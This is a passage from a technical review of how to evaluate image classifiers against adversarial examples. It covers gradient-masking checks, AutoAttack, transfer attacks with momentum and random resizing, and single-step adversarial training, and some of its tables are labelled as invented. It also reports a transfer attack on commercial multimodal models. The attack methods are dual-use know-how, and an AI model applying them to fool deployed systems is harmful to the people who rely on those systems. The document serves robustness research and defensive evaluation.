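| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The new attack uses the real encoding in the forward pass and replaces each jump with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. The same method works on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it. Against random resizing, the attack averages the gradient over many random choices. The designers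 of that defence had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

Another of the nine, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's units. The original tests used only a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step cut accuracy to 0% at an epsilon of 0.031.

In the designers' own tests of thermometer encoding, a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made on a different network cut it to 67%. The white-box attack must have been missing examples, so there was already reason to doubt the 80% figure.

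### Five checks on the attack

Similar comparisons can expose a weak attack before anyone has built a stronger one. These five come from *Obfuscated Gradients* and from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

1. Run FGSM and an iterative attack at the same epsilon. The iterative attack should cause more errors. If it causes fewer, it is probably stuck at a local maximum, has a badly chosen step size or contains a bug. Plotting the loss after each step helps to find the fault, because the loss should mostly rise.
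2. Run a black-box attack. One option is Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It should do worse than the white-box attack. If it does better, the gradients are probably masked. Compare the attacks image by image, since similar averages can hide images that only the black-box attack fools.
3. Increase epsilon until the error rate reaches 100%. At a max-norm epsilon of 0.5 on the [0,1] scale, where every image can become the same grey square, accuracy above the level of guessing means that the attack has failed. Use an iterative attack for this check, since FGSM can fall short of 100% even without masking.
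4. Try at least 10,000 random perturbations of each image. If noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is overlooking easy ones.
5. Restart the attack from at least ten random points and, separately, double the number of steps. Accuracy should hardly change. A large drop means that the search hadn't finished and that more computation would probably lower accuracy further.

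The fifth check needs to start with many steps. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an epsilon of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million.

Failing a check means the measured accuracy is probably too high. Passing all five doesn't prove robustness, and Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient".

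### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They describe a defended CIFAR-10 network attacked in the max norm on 1,000 test images.

| Attack | Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91% |
| Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 8/255 | 89% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 74% |
| Basic iterative method, 100 steps | 8/255 | 70% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 random starts | 8/255 | 69% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 48% |
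| Basic iterative method, 100 steps | 0.5 | 35% |

The iterative method beats FGSM, noise does much worse than the gradient attacks, and the random starts change little. A paper that reported only these results would put robust accuracy at 69%.

The network fails the other two checks. Square Attack leaves accuracy 21 points lower than the best gradient attack, although it uses less information. At an epsilon of 0.5, the iterative method leaves 35% of the images correctly classified, whereas turning them all grey would leave about 10%. The gradient is probably zero around many of the images, which would explain both failures. It would also explain why the random starts agreed, since each would begin in the same flat region and stay there.

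The evidence shows only that robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 48%. Combining the attacks image by image could lower that bound further. If the gradient attacks fooled some images that Square Attack missed, and those made up 5% of all the images, the bound would be 43%. The tester should next look at the images that only Square Attack fooled, count the zeros in their gradients and repeat PGD with a loss computed from the logits.

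### Planting an example for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test that alters the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, they keep every layer except the last. They then draw random points well inside the epsilon limit and others exactly on it, and train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every point they drew on the limit is an adversarial example for the original image. They run the original attack on the altered network and count how often it succeeds. They also try random points, to check that the planted examples aren't too easy to find.

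Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. However, the altered network used in the test has only two labels and a new last layer, so an attack that passes could still fail on the original network.

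Loss curves can reveal a broken attack, but even a smoothly rising one doesn't measure how robust a model is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained to recognize pictures of clothing. Networks trained with different epsilons had substantially different robust accuracies, but their loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished the networks better.

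### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many evaluations fail because someone has to choose the attack's settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this choice with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted
- APGD aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn, with a different loss
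- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at each of nine wrong labels
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks.

The new loss in the second attack addresses the problem that undid distillation. In its untargeted form it is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

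For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the new loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same value, so scaling up a network's logits can't mask this loss. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label. It requires at least three labels, and its targeted form requires four. Across 43 models trained for robustness in the max norm, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the new loss.

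Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and say that it isn't the ultimate attack.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published models, usually with max-norm epsilons of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 defences on the leaderboard. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. If the two differ, AutoAttack overstated the model's robustness, so a paper that compares a new defence with earlier ones should use the lower figure.

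### Which parts of AutoAttack matter

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models to measure what each attack contributes. The table gives the cumulative share of images fooled after each attack in the sequence, for an adversarially trained network and for one with masked gradients. The epsilon is 8/255.

| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained | Masked gradients | Passes per image, adversarially trained |
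|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 64.3% | 196 |
| Plus targeted APGD | 32.2% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| Plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the adversarially trained network, more than three-quarters of the computation added nothing. Two other networks without masked gradients gave nearly the same result. On the network with masked gradients, Square Attack fooled another 11% of the images. Testers can't know in advance whether a network masks its gradients, so dropping Square Attack to save time would remove the part of the suite that reveals masking. Running it on a sample of the images would be a sensible compromise.

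Random starting points and averaging over random transformations changed the results by about 0.1 points in most cases. Averaging is meant for randomized defences, so its small effect on these networks doesn't justify skipping it when testing such a defence.

### Where standard suites still overstate robustness

AutoAttack doesn't show how close it came to the worst case. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a model's high score could come from a strong defence or a weak attack. They built suites of minimum-norm attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models they hadn't used to design the suites. They made the comparison with AttackBench's optimality measure, computed against a reference pool of attacks.

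With up to 12,000 passes per image, Scionis and colleagues' suites matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models in the max norm and 12 in the L2 norm. AutoAttack was never more than one percentage point behind in the max norm, but it was almost five points behind on one ImageNet model in the L2 norm (93.7% against 98.4%). The comparison favours the new suites, because the reference pool consists of the same attacks and because the researchers had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten epsilons. It still suggests that AutoAttack's max-norm results for adversarially trained models are close to the best that known attacks can achieve, and that its L2 results are less reliable.

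Even when all the attacks are strong, testing at a single epsilon can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues changed epsilon from its usual L2 value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. The choice of norm matters too. Besides the MNIST network trained for the max norm, Croce and colleagues found that established attacks also overstated the L2 robustness of some networks built for provable robustness.

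### Attacks built for one defence

A fixed suite of attacks can't cover every new defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents such attacks on 13 published defences. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and source code, looked for reasons it might still be vulnerable and built an attack around what they found.

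The right attack depends on the defence. If a model rejects suspicious inputs, the attack must fool the detector as well as the classifier. If the defence cleans the image before classifying it, the attack must include the cleaning step. Limiting the attacker's computation isn't a fair way to make a defence look better. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives the example of two models, one of which takes ten times as long to attack but is no more robust.

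AutoAttack was still the usual standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several epsilons on 1,024 images. For an adversarially trained network with no unusual parts, AutoAttack at several epsilons plus the five checks is adequate evidence by the standards of 2025 and 2026. A defence that adds randomness, image cleaning, a detector or a step without a useful derivative also needs an adaptive attack, preferably one that has passed a test with planted examples. Resistance to FGSM, or to PGD with default settings, is not adequate for either kind of model. Researchers should also release the code and trained weights so that others can try to break the model.

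### What a report of an FGSM result must contain

An FGSM result can still be useful as a baseline if readers can reproduce it and compare it with other results. The report should give

- the model, its training method and its accuracy on unaltered images
- the dataset, the number of images and whether the attack ran only on correctly classified ones
- the norm, the epsilon and the pixel scale, including any rescaling before the first layer
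- whether the attack was targeted, and which label the loss used
- the loss function, and whether it used logits or probabilities
- whether the attack clipped the result to valid pixel values and rounded it to 8 bits
- whether it tried one epsilon or kept the best of several
- the software library and its version
- the accuracy under a stronger attack on the same images at the same epsilon

Authors often leave out the pixel scale. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, list two FGSM attacks on ImageNet models, with max-norm epsilons of 0.25 and 1, in a table that gives no scale. An epsilon of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole picture if pixels run from 0 to 1, but would change each pixel by at most one brightness level if they run from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-255 scale, a change of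 0.25 would disappear when the image was saved as an ordinary file. Durgule states that pixels run from 0 to 1 with no further rescaling, and gives the step size and the number of steps and restarts.

A complete result fits in two sentences, as in this invented example: "Untargeted FGSM (TorchAttacks 3.5.1, using cross-entropy on the correct label, clipping and no rounding) lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from 94% to 18% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a max-norm epsilon of 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1 and no further rescaling. AutoAttack lowered it to 0% on the same images at the same epsilon."

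## Testing a model with examples made on another model

An attacker without access to a model's weights can make adversarial examples on another model, the source, and hope that they transfer to the target. Testers can do the same when they suspect that a defended model's own gradients are masked.

### What to count

A transfer test has five steps:

1. Choose a source model whose weights are available.
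2. Keep only the images that the source and the target both classify correctly.
3. Attack the source at a stated epsilon.
4. Feed the altered images to the target and count its errors.
5. Feed it the same images with random noise of the same size, as a control.

Without the second step, the result includes errors that the target would have made without the attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks classified correctly in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). Kurakin and colleagues filtered only by the source, keeping images that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and then counted how many of those the target got wrong. This rule suits an attacker who uses only the examples that fool the source.

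### Different designs and different data

Szegedy and colleagues used the L-BFGS attack to make adversarial examples for each of their six MNIST models, then tested each set on the other five models. The table shows the error rates of the three targets that made almost no errors on the unaltered training images. Distortion is again the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Examples made for | Distortion | Two layers of 100 units | Two layers of 200 units | Autoencoder |
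|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

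The examples that transferred best were also the most distorted, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the source model from the effect of the size of the distortion. The table also leaves out the linear targets, whose results show why error rates on transferred examples should be compared with error rates on unaltered images. The linear model with extreme weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the network with 100 units per layer, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

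In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They used a network with two layers of 100 units to make adversarial examples from test images, then tested the examples on two other networks. These were a network with a different architecture trained on the same half and a network with the same architecture trained on the other half.

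| Test images | Same half, different design | Other half, same design |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Minimal perturbations, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The minimal perturbations barely transferred to the network trained on the other half. The error rate of 5.9% is less than four points above its ordinary error rate. Making the same perturbations about 1.6 times as long raised it to 43%, while noise of that size did almost nothing. (The printed formula for the enlargement divides by the L2 norm, which would make the perturbations about 17 times shorter. The distortions in the table show that Szegedy and colleagues must have divided by the per-pixel measure.)

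Across all pairs, enlarged perturbations caused error rates of 96% to 98% on networks trained on the same half and 22% to 50% on networks trained on the other half. Shared training data therefore helps transfer considerably but isn't necessary for it.

### Why the smallest perturbations transfer poorly

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the source model's boundary, and another model's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Suppose the source is the three-feature classifier with weights (2, −3, 1) and the target has weights (2, −2.5, 1.5). For the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), the source's score is 0.9 and the target's is 1.05. The shortest perturbation lowers the source's score to zero but the target's only to 0.21. Making the perturbation 1.6 times as long lowers the scores to −0.54 and −0.29, so both models misclassify the input.

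Kurakin and colleagues found the same effect of perturbation size on ImageNet. When they raised epsilon from 8 to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target model rose by more than 20%. An attacker without access to the target therefore has a reason to use a larger epsilon than is needed to fool the source.

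### Shared weights as an explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly along the target's gradient. They also proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data, so different networks would be sensitive to similar directions and give the same wrong labels. In the example above, the two classifiers' weights have the same signs, so FGSM takes the same step on both, and an epsilon of 0.2 fools both.

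To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, which is much less linear. They looked at the images that the maxout network got wrong.

| Target | Gives maxout's wrong label, all such images | Gives maxout's wrong label when it also errs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

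Dividing the first column by the second gives the share of these images that each target also misclassified, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. As the theory predicts, the softmax classifier, which is linear, misclassified more of the images and agreed more often with the original model on the wrong label.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain all the errors that transfer. An RBF network choosing among the nine wrong labels at random would agree with maxout 11% of the time, but the observed rate was 54.3%. They infer that the RBF network is partly linear, but the agreement might also arise because some digits look alike, since any two classifiers might confuse a 4 with a 9. Comparing the models' errors on unaltered digits would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Similar weights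 also don't explain why examples can transfer better in one direction than the other. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiment, examples from the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, against 6.6% in the other direction, although the distortions were similar.

### One step transferred better than many

Kurakin and colleagues found that repeating the gradient step made a large difference to transfer, although it would make little difference if networks were truly linear. They made examples on four Inception networks at an epsilon of 16 and tested each set on the other three. The table gives averages over the networks, calculated from their results.

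| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate, successful examples only | Error rate on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The attack that was most effective against the source model transferred worst. Its examples produced a 31% error rate on the target model, only about nine points above the networks' ordinary rate of roughly 22%.

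The counting rule exaggerates FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method. The advantage is 15 points among successful examples but only five among all images. FGSM succeeds on fewer images, presumably the easier ones, and the transfer rate leaves out the rest. When Dong and colleagues counted every image and used only images that all the networks had classified correctly, FGSM still transferred better in 10 of 12 pairs of ordinarily trained networks. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, for example, it succeeded on 28.2% of images, against 22.8% for the iterative method.

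Both groups suggest that iterative attacks overfit, meaning they exploit details of the source model that other models don't share. The classifier with a ReLU unit from earlier sections shows how this can happen. Its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 10 max(0, x₂ − 0.3). Let the target be the same classifier without the ReLU unit but with 0.6 added to its score.

| Attack on the source, epsilon 0.3 | Altered input | Source score | Target score |
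|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | (0.2, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Iterative | (0.2, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The iterative attack changes the second feature less than FGSM does, which keeps the source model's ReLU unit off. This fools the source model but leaves part of the perturbation budget unused against the target model. FGSM does not account for the unit, so it fails on the source model but succeeds on the target.

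Perturbation size may also affect how well the examples transfer. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. An iterative attack with ten steps of ε/10 moves a pixel that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, so its perturbations are usually smaller in the L2 norm. Comparing the attacks at equal max norm doesn't remove this difference.

### How momentum and random resizing reversed the result

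Dong and colleagues kept the iterative attack but made its direction steadier. Their momentum iterative FGSM adds each new gradient to a running total and moves by the signs of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁ and xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how much of the earlier total remains. At μ = 0 the attack is the ordinary iterative method, and transfer was best at about μ = 1, where all past gradients count equally. The success rate for examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 rose to 48.8%. Successive updates pointed in more similar directions than without momentum, which Dong and colleagues believe helps the attack escape regions specific to the source model. They add that steadier updates also make the perturbation larger in the L2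 norm. Their experiments don't separate the two effects.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, addressed overfitting by varying the data, as engineers do in training. At each step, with probability one half, their attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. The perturbation therefore has to work on many versions of the image. They attacked Inception v3 with an epsilon of 15 on the 0-to-255 scale and used only images that every network classified correctly. The last column is for a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples from other models.

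| Attack | Source | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Iterative with random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Iterative with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

Random resizing alone did not beat FGSM on every target, but the combination beat it by a wide margin on all of them and still fooled the source model almost every time.

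Attacking several sources at once also removes FGSM's advantage over the iterative method, even without momentum. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average and tested the examples on a fourth. When the fourth was Inception v3, FGSM fooled it on 45.7% of images, the iterative method on 72.1% and the momentum version on 87.9%. A perturbation that has to fool three networks can't depend on features peculiar to one of them. Dong and colleagues won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference with momentum attacks on groups of models.

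### What transfer benchmarks compare against

The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses momentum iterative FGSM as the default base for most other kinds of attack. Its untargeted attacks take ten steps on ResNet-50 with an epsilon of 16/255, twice the usual value for white-box tests on CIFAR-10. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which favours attacks that overfit to it. The averages below cover only the other 12 targets, five of which are defences.

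| Attack | Average success | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| Momentum iterative FGSM | 33.1% | 14.5% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 45.6% | 27.5% |
| MEF, the best gradient-based attack | 75.7% | 68.4% |
| OPS, the best input-transformation attack | 90.4% | 90.6% |

MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high at nearby points, and OPS averages over many transformations and random perturbations. The benchmark's averages may include errors that the target model would make without an attack, since its formula counts every wrong label. The benchmark's adversarially trained target had error rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% under the first three attacks, so most of those errors probably have little to do with the attack.

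Other benchmarks start from the plain iterative attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) builds its transfer attacks around iterative FGSM, and *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses PGD as the baseline for 23 attacks. Both benchmarks have versions from 2025. A claim of progress also needs a comparison with the best earlier attack of the same kind. In the 2026 benchmark, several gradient-based attacks scored below an older one that they should have replaced. Zhao and colleagues found that random resizing, the earliest input-transformation attack they tested, beat all its successors once every attack averaged over the same number of transformed copies.

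The number of steps can also distort a comparison between attacks. According to *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024), ten steps became the default after the momentum attack, although the best number differs between attacks and the choice strongly affects the results of plain iterative FGSM. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps. *SoK* (2023), a review of pitfalls in black-box evaluation, recommends comparing attacks at equal running time.

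The choice of models matters as much as the choice of attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary models. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that many supposedly black-box tests assume the attacker knows the target's training data or number of classes, which inflates the results. Brau et al. (2025), in *TransferBench*, tested attacks that make examples on several source models and then refine them by querying the target. The attacks did poorly in harder settings, and the queries helped little or not at all.

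Transfer attacks also work on current commercial systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a targeted attack on six commercial models that process images and text. The attack succeeded 69.5% of the time after 100 steps and 85.5% after 300, with no further gain from 400 or 500.

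## Training a model on single-step examples

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples while a network learns and teaching it to label them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried it with the L-BFGS attack, which made large experiments impractical because it needs about 3,000 gradients per image. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 180 million gradients for the attack alone, compared with 60,000 for FGSM.

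### The first results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

½L(x, y) + ½L(x + ε sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

They generated new FGSM examples throughout training, so the attack always targeted the current weights. They tried only equal weights for the two losses.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a maxout network's error rate on ordinary test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84% with adversarial training. That is ten digits in 10,000, which could be chance. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The benefit was clearer in this larger network, which had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it.

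Adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same max norm left the error rate between 86% and 91%. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the FGSM examples it misclassified.

FGSM examples made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly higher than the 17.9% from examples made on the adversarially trained network itself. This early result suggests mild gradient masking.

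### One step resisted, many steps not

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They targeted the least likely label with their single-step examples. They drew a new epsilon for each image, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because a network trained with one fixed epsilon became robust only to that value. The table gives accuracies at an epsilon of 16.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
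|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on single-step examples made the network almost immune to single-step attacks but gave it practically no protection against iterative ones. Even at an epsilon of 2, its accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class method was only 29.1%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues thought the network would still be protected against black-box attacks, because iterative examples rarely transfer between models.

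The failure was less severe on MNIST. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 20-layer network in the same way and tested it at an epsilon of 0.3. Its accuracy was 94.5% under FGSM and 60.2% under the basic iterative method. The Carlini–Wagner attack found an adversarial example within epsilon for 54 of 100 digits.

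### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM examples made with the correct label. At an epsilon of 16, it classified 87.0% of FGSM examples correctly but only 76.6% of unaltered images. The higher accuracy on FGSM examples can't be robustness, because an attacker is free to leave an image alone, so accuracy under a competent attack is never higher than accuracy on unaltered images.

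This happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In the three-feature classifier from earlier sections, FGSM adds ε(−1, 1, −1) to every positive input and ε(1, −1, 1) to every negative one. A linear classifier can't exploit this, but a network with hidden units could learn to recognize the two patterns and infer the label from them.

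Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the example made with the correct label but misclassifies the one made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, and also with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. In Goodfellow's MNIST network, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

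They therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM based on the correct label, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead. The advice matters most for networks trained on single-step examples, since an ordinary network could not have learned the patterns in those examples.

### When training on FGSM examples raises the test error

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples could also reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. They took four trained networks and trained each for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on perturbed images. With FGSM examples, the test error rose from 1% to 4.4% for a LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5% to 21.2% for a Network in Network model on CIFAR-10, and the other two networks also got worse. Training on DeepFool's much smaller perturbations slightly improved all four.

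This doesn't contradict the earlier MNIST result, because the set-ups differ. Goodfellow's group trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images and kept updating the perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group used only perturbed images and kept the same ones for all five epochs. They attribute their result to the size of the FGSM perturbations, which can make a 1 actually look like a 7. They also found that doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations made the resulting network less robust, which supports this explanation. The experiment is good evidence against training on oversized perturbations, but weak evidence against FGSM training in general.

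### How training can weaken the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why resistance to single-step attacks had been such weak evidence of robustness. Training on FGSM examples equally rewards two ways of achieving a low loss on them. The network can be robust to every perturbation within epsilon, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction.

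On an ordinary Inception v3, one step towards the least likely label reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from Kurakin's study. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's but misleading, whereas in defensive distillation the gradients vanish.

Their remedy for the attacker is to take a small random step before computing the gradient:

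x′ = x + α sign(n) and x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇L(x′, y))

Here n is random Gaussian noise and α is half of epsilon in their ImageNet tests. The attack still needs only one gradient.

A classifier with one feature shows why this works. Its score depends on t, the change to the feature, and a positive score is correct. The score is 0.5 + 5t for t between −0.02 and 0.02, stays at 0.4 below that range, and falls from 0.6 by 10 per unit of t above it. At t = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM lowers the feature and the score never drops below 0.4, whatever the epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.1, a random first step of 0.05 raises the feature half the time. The slope at t = 0.05 is negative, so the second step raises the feature again, to t = 0.1, where the score is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong.

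The table gives error rates on ImageNet at an epsilon of 16/256, for attacks aimed at the least likely label.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained network worked better when they started with a random step than with a gradient step, so the local gradient was misleading.

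Transferred examples revealed the same weakness. Single-step examples made on other networks caused error rates of 35% to 36% on the adversarially trained network, against 26.6% for examples made on the network itself, so its protection against black-box attacks was also weaker than it had seemed. Examples made on single-step-trained networks were weak even against other networks. On CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues found that an ordinary network correctly classified 31.6% of such examples, compared with 16.2% of those made on another ordinary network.

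Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't distort. For an Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, but it gave little protection against white-box iterative attacks. An MNIST network trained on the new random-step attack also remained vulnerable to iterative attacks, classifying over 90% of the random-step examples correctly but only 18.0% of PGD examples.

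### The return of single-step training

For a few years researchers regarded PGD training as the only version that worked, despite the computation it required. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) then showed in *Fast is better than free* that a small change makes single-step training work too. They start from a uniformly random point within ε of the image, take one FGSM step of 1.25ε and clip the result to within ε of the image. Tramèr's version started from a random corner of a smaller box and took a shorter step. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Tramèr's version averaged 35% robust accuracy, with enormous variation between runs, while the new one gave 86% with little variation.

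They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps, same speed-ups | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |
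| PGD, 7 steps, as published in 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |

Under equal conditions, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than Wong and colleagues' method and took 5.7 times as long. Their conclusion that the method is as effective as PGD training is true only of the last row, which comes from a different network and a weaker test attack.

Most of the speed-up also came from techniques other than FGSM. The new method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, compared with 83 hours for the 2017 code. But PGD training took only 17.5 minutes when Wong and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic. Those two techniques made training about 280 times faster, and the single-step attack made it less than three times faster again.

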